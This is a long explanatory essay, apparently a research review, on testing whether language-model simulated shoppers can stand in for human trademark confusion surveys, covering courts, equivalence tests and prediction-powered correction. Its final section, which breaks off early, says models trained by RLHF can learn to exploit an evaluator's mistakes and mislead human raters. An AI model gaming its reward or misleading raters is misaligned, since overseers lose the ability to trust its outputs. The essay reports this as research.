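In *Pegnatori v. Pure Sports Technologies*, a 2023 patent dispute about softball bats, a federal court in South Carolina declined to rely on ChatGPT's definition of "foam". A patent's words mean what a person skilled in the field would have understood when the inventor applied, and ChatGPT's definition wasn't specific to that field or date. A trademark expert would face a similar objection if a model's answers represented the general public when the relevant population was, say, recent buyers of softball bats.

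All three cases involved a chatbot's answer to a question about a word. A simulated confusion survey would be a different kind of evidence, because it would be used to predict how many people in a defined population would make a mistake. A judge's willingness to look up a word in ChatGPT is little evidence that a court would accept that prediction.

### What a court would need to know

Hacohen and Elkin-Koren argue that courts can use models as evidence of majority views if three conditions are met. First, the majority view must matter to the legal question. It clearly does when a court decides whether a brand name has become generic, but it doesn't settle whether a precaution was reasonable, because everyone might be careless. Second, the method must suit the question and produce stable results. Third, the other side must have a fair chance to challenge it.

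To check stability, they recommend varying the wording and comparing several models to see whether the answers agree. They also suggest combining models to reduce individual errors, though in Bang and colleagues' tests the best combination was hardly better than the best single model. Developers train chatbots to be helpful and inoffensive, which can move their answers away from what most people think. This may have happened with Arbel's consent ratings.

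One way to avoid the influence of a lawyer's wording is to hide the disputed phrase and let the model complete the original text. Hacohen and Elkin-Koren tried this on a Michigan case in which a policyholder waited nearly two years to tell its insurer about a lawsuit, although the policy required notice "as soon as practicable". In all three runs, GPT-2 replaced the phrase with a 30-day limit. Hacohen and Elkin-Koren think such a result could support the court's conclusion that two years was too long.

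This is weak evidence, even as an illustration. Three identical outputs from one small, old model amount to a single observation, and most of the remaining text made no sense. The method also shows what the people who draft insurance policies tend to write, not what policyholders expect. Hacohen and Elkin-Koren themselves raise that concern about standard contracts. Text completion would be further limited for trademarks because people rarely write down who they mistakenly believe is behind a product.

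Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein are more sceptical in a 2026 article discussed by Hacohen and Elkin-Koren and by Purushothama and colleagues. They identify two gaps between what models produce and what courts need. A model may not give the same answer twice, and even a consistent answer may not reflect how people understand a word. They also doubt that varying prompts and comparing models would solve the problem. The GPT-5 findings support their distinction, since the model's answers became more stable but still did not closely match people's.

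They object mainly to judges consulting models on their own. They don't object in the same way when one side in a lawsuit submits a model's output, because then "the trial process is the verification process". The opponent can ask the expert which model they used, how many prompts they tried and whether they left out unfavourable runs. For that to work, the expert has to keep and disclose everything. Otherwise, an expert could run a simulated survey fifty times in an afternoon and submit only the most favourable result. Doing the same with human surveys would be far too expensive.

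Arbel suggests that judges who want to consult a model could follow Federal Rule of Evidence 706, which covers court-appointed experts. Both sides could then object to the model or the prompt and propose alternatives. In August 2025, the federal judiciary's rules committee published a draft Rule 707, which would hold machine-generated evidence to the same reliability standard as expert testimony.

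Under that standard, the court would need to know the method's typical error on questions like the one in dispute. For a simulated confusion survey, that means its error on confusion surveys of the same format, with a similar universe and products. Showing that a model usually predicts opinion polls well, or that it reproduces Jaeger's finding about common practice, would not be enough.

Planning a case requires much less accuracy than providing evidence for it. Arbel imagines a regulator testing whether "made from natural fruit" misleads people about a juice with artificial flavours. One simulated group sees only the front of the pack, and the other also sees the ingredients. If the first group is much more likely to think the juice is entirely natural, the regulator has a reason to pay for research with real consumers. Weemaes, Sappenfield and Giri's advice is consistent with this difference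 in accuracy, since they recommend synthetic surveys for planning but not as evidence. The International Trademark Association is interested in a more ambitious use, AI that helps analyse likelihood of confusion itself, which would require the greater accuracy.

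## How can trademark surveys test a language model?

A search of research papers, news and the wider web in late 2026 found no study that gave a language model an Eveready, Squirt or Teflon survey and compared its answers with people's. Such a study may still exist, since litigation consultants have reasons to run these tests privately.

Most work on AI and trademarks has not tested whether models can stand in for consumers. Xu and Ashley compared models with legal experts, not consumers. INTA and FTI Consulting's *Exploring the Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Likelihood of Confusion Analysis* (2026) is about helping trademark examiners apply a US list of thirteen factors, such as how similar the names are. The law firm Dorsey has built a tool that analyses survey research but doesn't answer surveys. Weemaes and colleagues are running an experiment on synthetic survey data, but it concerns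 people's tendency to overstate traits that society values.

Court decisions can't replace survey results as a test of a language model. According to *IPSC Breakout Session 3 Trademark Confusion & Consumer Perception*, Thomas Reichert used a language model to record how courts had weighed each factor in around 11,000 opinions on confusion. Two factors, the similarity of the names and the closeness of the products, were enough to predict 93.5 percent of outcomes. A model could use those two factors to predict most outcomes without being able to estimate whether a name confuses 5 percent of shoppers or 30 percent.

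Marketing research offers a better template. Yeykelis, Pichai and colleagues (2024), in *Using Large Language Models to Create AI Personas for Replication*, repeated 45 studies from the *Journal of Marketing* with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They used the original pictures, videos and questions, ran a separate session for each simulated participant, and matched each study's sample size. The simulations reproduced 76 percent of 111 main effects. The original studies had been published by May 2024 and this version of the model dates from June 2024, so its training data may have included some of them. A trademark survey test using this method would also have to deal with memorisation.

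### Collecting the surveys

For each survey, the researcher needs the pictures, the screening questions, the exact wording, every respondent's answers and the rules for coding them. Published accounts often leave some of this out. Poret and Isaacson and Botner give questions and results for six names, but without control groups.

Dorsey reports that since 2022, courts have criticised or excluded consumer surveys in about a third of the decisions that discuss them. A flawed survey is still a fair test of a language model if the researcher knows exactly what the interviewers asked, because a simulated respondent should answer as people did, even when the question was leading.

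The surveys should fall into three sets: published ones, sealed ones that courts or companies have kept confidential, and new ones that postdate the model's training. If the model's predictions are off by 4 points on the published surveys and by 12 on the others, it has probably memorised some of the published results. The sets would need similar mixes of formats and brands, or the gap might arise only because the sealed cases involve more obscure products. Sealed surveys would also include some results that companies chose not to submit, which would make the collection less biased. The researcher would need permission to use them and would need to run the model privately, so that the surveys don't end up in a later model's training data.

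Asking a model whether it remembers a result is a weaker check. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) asked three models for the published results of General Social Survey questions, ten times per question, and told them to answer only if they recalled the figures. The models replied every time that they did not. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?*, found that Claude Sonnet 5.5 recognised a published experiment in all 20 attempts but never reproduced the statistic shown to participants. Having read about a survey may therefore change a model's answers even if the model cannot quote the result.

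A project by Rebecca Tushnet, Chris Sprigman and Stephan Tontrup could provide a new test. *IPSC Breakout Session 3 Trademark Confusion & Consumer Perception* describes their plan to explain to respondents what "affiliation" means before asking about it. Someone who sees Poppi Lemon-Lime soda and thinks of Sprite may answer that there is a "connection", although she isn't mistaken about who makes it. If the explanation lowers the share of such answers among people, simulated respondents should show a similar drop. A model that already uses the legal definition would show no change.

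### Inventing products

Researchers can also invent products and run new human surveys on them. In an Eveready survey the older brand has to be real, so they would invent only the later product. In a Squirt survey they could invent both products.

The invented products should vary in how similar the names are, how many people recognise the older brand, and how closely related the goods are. Two levels of each make eight combinations, and five products per combination make 40 surveys. With 200 people in each survey's test group and 200 in its control group, the surveys would need 16,000 interviews, although each person could answer about several unrelated products. Some surveys should be run twice, because the gap between repeats shows how closely any model could match the survey results. The researchers would also have to keep AI-written answers out of the human sample, ideally by interviewing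 at least some people in person.

### Running the model

The simulated test and control groups need separate sessions, as in Arbel's experiments, but the same simulated person can be in both groups. Shao and colleagues did this when they repeated two experiments on climate opinions. They built each simulated participant from answers a real participant gave before the experiment, then questioned it with and without the experimental message. Using the same simulated people in both groups removes one source of chance differences between the groups.

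Before the first session, the researcher should register the model version, the prompts, the number of sessions and the coding rules. Coders should receive human and simulated answers mixed together, without knowing which are which.

Coding errors distort results most when they differ between the test and control groups. In a second study, Shao and colleagues simulated group discussions, some with an AI facilitator, and had GPT-4o record which facts came up. A person then checked some of the transcripts. In five discussions simulated with a Mistral model, the person's counts were on average only 0.2 facts lower than GPT-4o's. But the person's counts were 0.67 lower in discussions without the facilitator and 0.5 higher in those with it, which changed the facilitator's estimated effect by 1.17 facts. Similarly, a coder who misses a few confused answers in the test group and wrongly counts a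 few in the control group may look accurate overall but understate net confusion.

### What the model would have to get right

Ranking products from most to least confusing is probably the easiest task for a language model. A fair baseline is a simple formula based on how similar the names and goods are, since those two factors predict court decisions well. A model that can't beat the formula adds little, and a lawyer couldn't rely on it even to choose the safest of ten proposed names. The test needs many products to estimate the model's accuracy precisely. If predicted and actual confusion correlate at 0.72 across 20 products, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.41 to 0.88. With 100 products, it narrows to about 0.61 to 0.80.

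The level of net confusion is harder to predict. A model that ranks products well but gets the levels wrong has learned what makes products confusing, but not how often real shoppers confuse them.

A model can also match the level of confusion among people for the wrong reason, so researchers should check how its answers change when they remove the disputed feature. They could show the Ever-Ready lamp under an unrelated name, then with the original name in different lettering. In each case, confusion should change about as much among simulated buyers as among people. If simulated buyers are just as confused under the unrelated name, the model is relying on something else, such as the lamp's shape or text about the lawsuit in its training data.

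The size of the response matters as well as its direction. In one of the climate experiments, people learned that 79 percent of Americans think the country should try to fight global warming. Shao and colleagues report that this moved people's beliefs about public opinion by 0.351 standard deviations, but moved Claude Sonnet 5.5's simulated beliefs by 0.065. If a model underresponded to a brand name in the same proportion, it would show about 3 points of net confusion where people showed 15.

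Next, the model should reproduce the gap between survey formats. Testing this requires new data from people randomly assigned to an Eveready or a Squirt survey of the same products. It would also help to vary the wording slightly, because four studies in *Fixing Ever-ready* found that small changes had a surprisingly large effect on Eveready results. If a model gives nearly the same percentage whatever the format, that percentage probably reflects how strongly the model associates the two brands, not how people would answer the question.

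Answers to open-ended questions show whether the model's reasons resemble people's. Researchers could compare what share of simulated and human respondents mention the name, the packaging or the type of product, and what share admit to guessing. In October 2026, Nielsen Norman Group's *Synthetic Users vs. Human Respondents* reported that AI-generated respondents pointed to the same conclusion as 604 people but gave far fewer distinct answers. Simulated shoppers might similarly match the survey's percentages without matching people's reasons. That would make them less trustworthy for an unfamiliar kind of product, where their usual reasons might not apply.

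The variation in respondents' certainty may be the hardest result for a model to reproduce. Few of the people who connected WINEBUD with Anheuser-Busch were confident about it. A simulation in which they were all fairly sure could still match the confusion rate, but guesses would be recorded as beliefs. Only a few experiments have measured certainty, so researchers should repeat them with people before concluding that a model fails this test.

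The order of difficulty is a guess, and a model might do well on a hard task and badly on an easier one. Which tasks matter depends on how the results will be used. A company choosing between draft names needs only the ranking, while an expert who offers a court a percentage also needs the level and the response to the disputed feature.

### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

Suppose a human survey with 200 people per group finds net confusion of 15 points, with a standard error of 3.7, and a model predicts 9. The 6-point difference is not statistically significant, since it is less than two standard errors. But the model may still be inaccurate, because the survey may be too small to detect the error. With 50 people per group, even a prediction of 1 point would not differ significantly from 15. If researchers only test for a significant difference, they can make an inaccurate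 model pass by using a small human sample.

Equivalence testing reverses the burden of proof. The researcher first chooses a margin *ε*, the largest error that would be acceptable, and starts from the assumption that the model's error is at least that large. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) writes this assumption as

|*d*(model) − *d*(human)| ≥ *ε*,

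where *d* is the size of an effect, in this case net confusion. The model passes only if two tests reject the assumption, one showing that the difference is above −*ε* and the other that it is below *ε*. At the usual 5 percent level, this is the same as requiring the 90 percent confidence interval for the difference to lie entirely between −*ε* and *ε*. In the example, the interval runs from about 0 to 12 points, so the model would fail with a margin of 10.

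The interval extends 1.645 standard errors each way. Running more sessions reduces the uncertainty in the model's figure but not in the human one, so no model can pass with a margin below 1.645 × 3.7, or about 6 points. The human survey would need about 950 people per group to give a perfect model an 80 percent chance of passing with a 5-point margin. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* suggests a typical margin of 0.01 for answers between 0 and 1, which is one percentage point here. A confusion survey would need more than 7,500 people per group for any model to meet that standard.

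The margin is better based on the size of error that would change a decision than on how much people differ. If a lawyer would sue over 15 points of net confusion but not over 10, the margin should be no more than 5. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) recommends using how much people differ for models that label data, which seems reasonable when people mostly agree. But the two human surveys on PRETZEL CRISPS were 28 points apart, and a margin that wide would let almost any model pass.

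Equivalence tests have a weakness of their own when there is little confusion to find. Suppose 12 percent of the test group and 10 percent of the control group are confused, with 200 people in each. Someone who always predicts zero net confusion, without looking at the product, would pass with a margin of 8 points. Shao and colleagues show how to check for this in advance. A constant prediction of zero passes whenever

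|human effect| + 1.645 × standard error < *ε*.

The left side is about 7 points in this example and 21 in the earlier one, so a pass with an 8-point margin means much more in the earlier case.

This problem is common. Shao and colleagues reanalysed GPT-4's predictions for 156 comparisons from survey experiments, using a margin of 0.2 standard deviations. GPT-4 passed 58 times, but predicting zero every time would also have passed 42 of those. The other 16 passes are evidence for GPT-4, because a model that ignored the experimental changes would be expected to get only 1.6 of them. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed on three of four measures in the climate experiments, and predicting zero would have passed on all three. A trademark test should still include products that confuse nobody, to catch false alarms, but should report the results for those products separately.

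Across many surveys, researchers can also estimate the model's typical error after removing the noise in the human results. Bang and colleagues make this kind of correction for their weekly polls by subtracting the expected squared sampling error. If a model's predictions typically miss the survey results by 7 points and the surveys' standard error is 3.7 points, the model's own typical error is √(7² − 3.7²), or about 5.9 points.

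### How large an error to expect

The best model that Bang and colleagues tested on older opinion surveys was worth 23 respondents, which means a typical error of about 9 points on a true share of 25 percent. Net confusion depends on the errors in both groups. If the typical errors are *a* and *b* and their correlation is *ρ*, the typical error in the difference is

√(*a*² + *b*² − 2*ρab*).

The table assumes a 9-point error in each group and true net confusion of 15 points. The ranges assume that errors follow a bell curve centred on zero. The last column gives the size of a human survey that would be equally accurate.

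| Source | Typical error in net confusion | 95% of results | Equivalent people per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model, unrelated errors (*ρ* = 0) | 12.7 points | −10 to 40 | 17 |
| Model, *ρ* = 0.5 | 9.0 points | −3 to 33 | 34 |
| Model, *ρ* = 0.8 | 5.7 points | 4 to 26 | 86 |
| Human survey | 3.7 points | 8 to 22 | 200 |

If its errors for the test and control groups are unrelated, the model could easily miss real confusion or report twice as much as there is. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, it would usually detect that some confusion exists, but it couldn't reliably distinguish net confusion of 15 points from 10. The results are slightly better if the model is also as accurate as 23 respondents for the control group. Its error on a control share of 10 percent is then only 6.3 points, and the error in net confusion falls to 11.0 points for unrelated errors and 5.5 points at a correlation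 of 0.8.

These figures are illustrations, because the worth of 23 comes from opinion questions and nobody has measured the correlation for a trademark survey. The closest evidence comes from Bang and colleagues' opinion polls, where models' errors about a subgroup and about the whole population correlate at 0.68 to 0.89. Errors for test and control groups might correlate similarly, since both groups answer the same questions about nearly the same product. But if a model's answers draw on training data about who really makes the disputed product, the resulting error affects only the test group, so subtracting the control result doesn't remove it. Running the proposed test would measure both the worth and the correlation.

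### Choosing a prompt after seeing the results

A researcher who tries many prompts and reports only the best can make a poor model look good. If each of 20 prompts has an independent 5 percent chance of passing by luck, at least one will pass 64 percent of the time. Prompts for the same model probably aren't independent, which lowers that figure, but the problem remains. Choosing the margin after seeing the results has a similar effect. When Shao and colleagues let the margin depend on each comparison's result, the number of comparisons on which an unresponsive model could beat a constant prediction of zero rose from 1.6 to 48.9.

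In litigation, lawyers may be tempted to choose the prompt that helps their client. Suppose 20 reasonable prompts give an average net confusion of 10 points, with a standard deviation of 5. The highest of the 20 would typically be about 19 points and the lowest about 1, so each side could present a figure that supports its case.

Experts who run human surveys have some of the same freedom, since they choose between the Eveready and Squirt formats and write the questions. Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, mentions recent criticism that trademark surveys are easy to manipulate in favour of one side. But judges and opposing experts know the two standard formats and can object to an unusual question. Simulated shoppers have no standard prompt, so an unusual one is harder to spot.

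Even a researcher with no stake in the result can choose a poor prompt. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* reports that changes which help a model match individuals can make its overall percentages less accurate. A prompt that pushes every simulated buyer towards the majority answer would have both effects. Researchers estimating net confusion should therefore select prompts by the error in that estimate, not by how many individual answers they match.

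Selecting prompts is legitimate if the final test uses different surveys. A researcher could compare prompts on half of the published surveys, choose the best one, and run it once, unchanged, on the sealed surveys and the new ones. Bang and colleagues took this approach with opinion polls, fixing their procedure before running it once on 126 questions from later reports. The best model was as informative as 33 respondents on those questions.

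An expert in a lawsuit can't check a prompt against a human survey of the disputed product, because the simulation is meant to replace that survey. The expert could use a prompt that had already passed this check on similar surveys, or both sides could agree on a set of prompts before anyone runs them. If net confusion then ranged from 4 to 19 points across the agreed prompts, the expert would have to report the whole range.

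## Can a small human sample correct a model's answers?

An expert who has only a simulation can't tell how far off it is. But if 100 real buyers take the same survey, the expert can have the model predict their answers, measure how far off the predictions are, and use that error to correct the model's estimate for a much larger group.

### The corrected estimate

Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference, after *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023). The researcher surveys a random sample of *n* people and obtains descriptions, such as age and income, of a much larger number, *N*, from the same population. The model predicts an answer for everyone in both groups. If *y* is a person's real answer (1 for confused, 0 for not confused) and *f* is the model's prediction, the estimate is

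(1/*N*) Σ *f* + (1/*n*) Σ (*y* − *f*),

where the first sum covers the larger group and the second covers the people who took the survey. In words, it is the model's average over many cases, plus the average human-minus-model gap on the cases that people also answered.

Suppose the model predicts that 40 percent of 10,000 buyers would connect the Ever-Ready lamp with Eveready batteries. Another 100 buyers take the survey, and 25 percent of them make the connection. The model predicted 38 percent for those 100, which is 13 points too high, so the corrected estimate for the 10,000 is 40 − 13 = 27 percent.

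The formula adds two points to the 25 percent because the model predicted slightly less confusion for the 100 buyers than for buyers in general. If the model has some ability to predict who will be confused, the sample probably contains slightly too few easily confused people, and the added points correct for that.

The estimate doesn't change if the model's predictions are too high or too low overall. If the model had predicted 60 percent for the 10,000 buyers and 58 percent for the 100, the estimate would still be 27 percent. A model that overstates brand awareness, or repeats a result from a court opinion, makes the same average error for both sets of buyers, so the error cancels. Correcting the test and control groups separately would also remove errors that affect only one of them, such as those caused by information about who really makes the disputed product. Confidence intervals based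 on uncorrected predictions missed the true value in every application in *Prediction-Powered Inference*.

### How much the model adds

An estimate can be right on average and still be imprecise. If 25 of 100 people surveyed are confused, the human survey alone has a standard error of 4.3 percentage points. The standard error of the corrected estimate depends on how much the gap *y* − *f* varies from person to person. If the model gives yes-or-no predictions that correlate with people's answers at only 0.20, the corrected estimate has a standard error of about 5.8 points, so the researcher would get a more precise estimate by ignoring the model. In this example, the correction reduces the standard error only if the correlation is above about 0.56.

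The remedy is to rely on the model only as far as it deserves. The tuned version of the estimate is

(average of *y*) + λ × (average of *f* in the larger group − average of *f* in the survey sample).

Setting λ to 1 gives the original formula, and setting it to 0 ignores the model. The best λ is the correlation between *y* and *f*, multiplied by the standard deviation of *y* and divided by that of *f*. Here λ is about 0.18, so the estimate moves by 0.18 × 2 points, from 25 to 25.4 percent.

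With the best λ and a very large *N*, a correlation of *r* reduces the variance (the square of the standard error) by a fraction *r*². Wei and Zhu (2026) explain in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* that *n* people then give an estimate as precise as *n*/(1 − *r*²) people would without the model.

| Correlation between predictions and answers | Reduction in variance | 100 people do the work of |
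|---|---|---|
| 0.145 | 2% | 102 |
| 0.20 | 4% | 104 |
| 0.50 | 25% | 133 |
| 0.71 | 50% | 200 |

The correlation of 0.20 is the average Peng and colleagues found for digital twins. To match it, a researcher would need answers to more than 500 questions from everyone in the larger group as well. With demographics alone, the average correlation was 0.145, which would add the equivalent of two people to a survey of 100.

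The gain is small because the method uses only the model's ability to predict how answers differ from person to person. If a model predicts 40 percent for every buyer, its two averages are identical and cancel out, leaving the human result unchanged. For the same reason, a model's direct estimate of the overall percentage is useless for this correction, however accurate it is.

The weighted average of human and simulated results that Bang and colleagues used gains more because it uses the model's overall level. But it gives a misleading answer when the model's error is unusually large, and it needs a record of past errors, which nobody has published for trademark surveys.

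Newer evidence also suggests that models predict individual answers poorly. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, examined four datasets, including the one from Peng and colleagues. They subtracted each question's average answer so that predicting the average would not count as predicting individuals. The remaining differences in predicted and actual answers had a squared correlation of 1.8 to 10.8 percent, enough to make a sample of 100 people as precise as one of 102 to 112. On the data from Peng and colleagues, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did worse than the older GPT-4.1.

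People's answers are consistent enough to be partly predictable. In one dataset, participants answered the same questions twice, about four weeks apart, and 61 percent of the variation around the average answer was stable. With a model that predicted all of that stable variation, 100 people would give as precise an estimate as about 258 people without it. An ordinary regression trained on other participants' answers to the same question did two to three times as well as the language model. The language model did much better on some topics than others. The question-specific differences it recovered made up 13.4 percent of the variation on ten questions about support for policies, but only 0.4 percent on 29 other questions. Questions about mistaking one lamp for another seem closer to those 29 than to the policy questions.

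Applying the correction has produced similarly modest gains. Wei and Zhu tried it on 83 questions about opinions and health, using census data for the larger group. Using statistical models trained on survey data was equivalent to adding 7 to 12 percent more respondents, and language models gave a smaller gain. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes a study that added 100,000 simulated decisions about moral dilemmas to 10,000 human ones. The combined data were equivalent to at most 11,275 human decisions.

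In *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025) tested the correction with 100 human answers to each of three questions, one about diet and two about economics and politics. Without the correction, the simulated averages were off by 35 to 86 percent of the true values, depending on how the researchers prompted or trained the models. With the tuned correction, the typical error fell to between 3 and 5 percent. The average λ was between 0.05 and 0.30, so this accuracy came mostly from the 100 people. The gain over using their answers alone was equivalent to having between 1 and 14 percent more respondents. With λ fixed at 1, the correction lost about a third or more of the human sample's value.

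Even the tuned version can do harm in a very small sample, because the researcher has to estimate λ from the same few people. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, show that for answers that follow a bell curve, the correction helps only if the correlation exceeds

1/√(*n* − 2).

At a correlation of 0.20, that requires more than 27 people. With 100 people, having to estimate λ shrinks the reduction in variance from 4 percent to about 3 percent. These figures are only a guide, because yes-or-no answers don't follow a bell curve. Mani and colleagues also warn that the usual formula for the confidence interval always makes the tuned estimate look more precise than the human survey alone, even when it is less precise. In one test with 20 people, the 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true value only 87 percent of the time. Estimating λ on one half of the sample and applying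 it to the other half fixes this, but at a correlation of 0.20 it raises the number of people required from more than 27 to more than 54.

### Wrong people and wrong responses

All these calculations assume that the survey sample and the larger group come from the same population. Tigre and Souto (2026), in *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?*, distinguish two ways a simulated panel can go wrong. It may simulate the wrong people, for example too many young ones, or it may simulate the right people but give them the wrong responses. Suppose a panel makes both mistakes about the buyers of a lamp:

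| Age | Share of real buyers | Share of simulated buyers | Real buyers confused | Simulated buyers confused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 | 50% | 80% | 10% | 20% |
| 50 and over | 50% | 20% | 40% | 50% |

True confusion is 25 percent and simulated confusion is 26 percent, so the panel looks excellent. For each age group, let *p* be its share of real buyers, *q* its share of simulated buyers, *m* its real confusion rate and *s* its simulated rate. The difference between the true and simulated totals is

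Σ (*p* − *q*)*m* + Σ *q*(*m* − *s*).

The first part is the error from simulating the wrong people, which makes the simulated total 9 points too low. The second is the error from simulating the wrong responses, which makes it 10 points too high. If the expert notices only that the panel is too young and reweights it to match real buyers, the estimate rises to 35 percent, and its overall error grows from 1 point to 10.

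Reweighting requires only the real buyers' ages, but correcting the responses requires real buyers' answers. Tigre and Souto therefore propose checks that lead to one of three verdicts:

- **Trust** means using the simulated results as they are. It requires human answers showing that the model tracks real responses in every subgroup that matters, and it applies only to that type of question, that population and that version of the model and prompt.
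- **Correct** requires the same evidence, plus a list of everyone the researchers invited, with a model prediction for each person and a record of who responded. Everyone must have had some chance of responding, and people's reasons for not responding must be unrelated to their answers once the researcher accounts for what the list shows about them.
- **Walk away** means relying on human data alone or collecting more. Cheap checks can lead to this verdict before anyone conducts an interview, for example if the simulated panel contains almost nobody like the real customers.

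Another reason not to use the models' answers is that different models rank the subgroups differently. Tigre and Souto suggest that when models agree, they probably reflect something real about the population, though they don't treat agreement alone as enough to justify trust. Their inference is doubtful because models from different companies make mostly the same errors.

Their main check is a slope showing how much real answers rise when simulated answers rise by one unit. A slope of 1 is ideal, and they accept anything from 0.5 to 1.5. They call these limits working defaults and don't apply them consistently. In one example, they treat a slope of 0.48 as a reason to abandon the simulated answers, while elsewhere they recommend correcting the answers at slopes of 0.21 to 0.28.

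The checks do show how much a verdict depends on the population. In a dataset about grocery prices, digital twins bought products 43.1 percent of the time and their human counterparts 44.1 percent. The slopes were between 0.80 and 0.93 across age, race and income groups, so the verdict was "trust". When Tigre and Souto changed the target to high-income shoppers, the slopes fell to between 0.21 and 0.28. The same twins were also much worse at reproducing common reasoning errors than at predicting purchases, so they may be poorly suited to a survey that counts mistakes.

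### When the people who answer are unusual

The correction can be wrong if the people who respond differ from those who don't. Tigre and Souto tested a method for handling this on two datasets that had both human and simulated answers for the same people. They hid some of the human answers, as if those people hadn't responded, then tried to recover the average for everyone. Their method predicts an answer for everyone invited, using the language model's answer as one input, then corrects the average prediction using the differences between respondents' actual and predicted answers. Respondents from groups with low response rates get more weight. For example, if only a quarter of young buyers respond, each of their differences counts four times.

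The method worked well when the chance of responding depended only on known traits, such as age. Its average error was at most 0.03 points on a 0-to-100 rating of political parties and 0.04 percentage points on the share of products bought. Its 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true value in 95 to 97 percent of the trials.

When the chance of responding depended on the answer, the method failed. The average error was 5.3 to 5.7 points on the party ratings and 1.8 percentage points on purchases, and the confidence intervals contained the true value at most 4 percent of the time. Tigre and Souto simulated the refusals because neither dataset recorded real ones, so the experiment doesn't show which kind of refusal is more common in practice.

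A confusion survey could suffer from the harmful kind. Suppose 25 percent of buyers are confused by the lamp, but buyers who don't connect the lamp with a familiar brand lose interest and are more likely to quit. If 30 percent of confused buyers finish the survey and only 20 percent of the others do, the survey will find 33 percent confusion. The model's answers can't reveal the problem, because the correction treats the answers of the people who finished as the truth.

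Most trademark surveys would not qualify for the "correct" verdict, because experts who recruit from online panels may not know who declined. The human survey alone has the same weakness, so this isn't a reason to prefer it. But an expert shouldn't claim that the correction fixes an unrepresentative sample.

### Correcting an average can harm a subgroup

A correction that is right for the whole population can be wrong for part of it. Krsteski and colleagues applied a single correction to all of their simulated answers about diet, then checked seven subgroups. The error fell in six, including men (from 13.9 to 8.7 percent), but rose for women, from 4.6 to 7.3 percent. The correction shifted everyone's answers by the same amount, which works well for a group only if the model's error for that group is close to its average error. *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data*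 (2026), a review of these methods, warns that subgroup errors can cancel in an overall average and still distort later analyses.

This matters for trademark surveys because the relevant population is often a small subgroup, the product's actual or likely buyers. Suppose 20 percent of adults buy portable lamps. A new lamp confuses 30 percent of these buyers because they know the older brand, but only 10 percent of everyone else. A model that assumes everyone knows the brand predicts 30 percent for both groups, which is right for buyers but too high for everyone else. True confusion among all adults is 14 percent, so a survey of the general public would show the model is 16 points too high. Subtracting 16 points from both predictions gives the right answer for all adults but puts buyers at 14 percent, less than half the true figure and just below the 15 percent that some courts have accepted.

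The expert therefore has to estimate the correction from buyers. A survey of 100 adults would include only about 20 buyers, and their confusion rate would have a standard error of about 10 percentage points. In practice, the expert would have to recruit a new sample of buyers, as in any other confusion survey.

The larger group must also consist of buyers, which is harder to arrange than in the studies above. Census data describe people's age and income, but not whether they buy lamps. A company's customer list would help, but in an ordinary infringement case the relevant buyers are the accused company's customers. The expert could instead screen several thousand people and show the lamp to only a few hundred of those who qualify. But the expert would already have recruited the others who qualified, and asking them about the lamp too might cost little more than having a model guess their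 answers.

Better predictions would also require better information about each buyer. The most useful fact is probably whether she recognises the older brand, but in an Eveready survey the interviewer can't ask that before showing her the lamp. Asking afterwards would not solve the problem, because seeing the lamp may have reminded her of the brand.

### Is this still a substitute for people?

If every new product requires new human answers, the model isn't replacing the respondents. Hullman and colleagues add that once researchers have enough human data to estimate the model's error reliably, they may be just as happy using the human data alone. That seems right for a single confusion survey, because the expert still needs real buyers, a suitable control product and a defensible questionnaire, and the human answers provide most of the evidence.

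The model can still lower the cost of a study. Hullman and colleagues think combining its answers with a human sample could be worthwhile where precision matters and the budget is tight, as in research on health interventions. The saving depends on the correlation between the model's answers and the human ones. At a correlation of 0.20, an expert who wanted the precision of 400 interviews would need 384, and saving 16 interviews would hardly justify explaining the method to a judge. The same saving might be worth more if the respondents were physicians, who are harder to recruit than soda drinkers.

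A model can reduce the number of interviews further when it has more information about each person. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026) reports one case in which a model's predictions improved precision as much as a sample nearly 50 percent larger would have. With a gain of 50 percent, about 267 interviews would give the same precision as 400. A confusion survey with a control group is also a randomised experiment, so the method would apply, but the gain would depend on having facts about each buyer that predict confusion.

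A real substitution would apply a correction learned from past surveys to a product that no human respondent has seen. If a model had been about 13 points too high on each of 40 earlier products, subtracting 13 points from its next estimate would be reasonable. But this would no longer be prediction-powered inference, because nothing would guarantee that the model makes the same error on the new product. The corrected estimate's accuracy would depend on how much the error varied across the earlier products, which a test against many trademark surveys would measure. Each human survey that an expert pairs with a model's predictions would add to the evidence on this variation, even if the model hardly improved that survey.

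Hullman and colleagues expect corrections to help more when models label text or images, because human labellers usually disagree less than survey respondents do. A developer with 100,000 chatbot answers to check could have people rate a random 1,000 and a model rate them all. If the two sets of ratings correlated at 0.8, combining them would estimate the share of unsafe answers as precisely as nearly 2,800 human ratings alone. The human ratings would not show which of the other 99,000 answers the model had misjudged.

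## What do AI evaluators learn when they imitate human raters?

Human ratings can correct an AI evaluator's estimate of how many chatbot answers are unsafe. But this correction doesn't help when developers train new models to produce answers the evaluator scores highly. If the evaluator has learned its raters' mistakes, the new model learns to exploit them.

### From human choices to a reward model

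The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, describe three steps:

1. People judge a model's outputs, often by reading two answers to the same question and choosing the better one.
2. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgments. It reads a question and an answer and produces a score, called the reward.
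3. Developers then train the original model to write answers that get higher rewards.

The reward model is needed because the third step involves far more answers than people could afford to rate.

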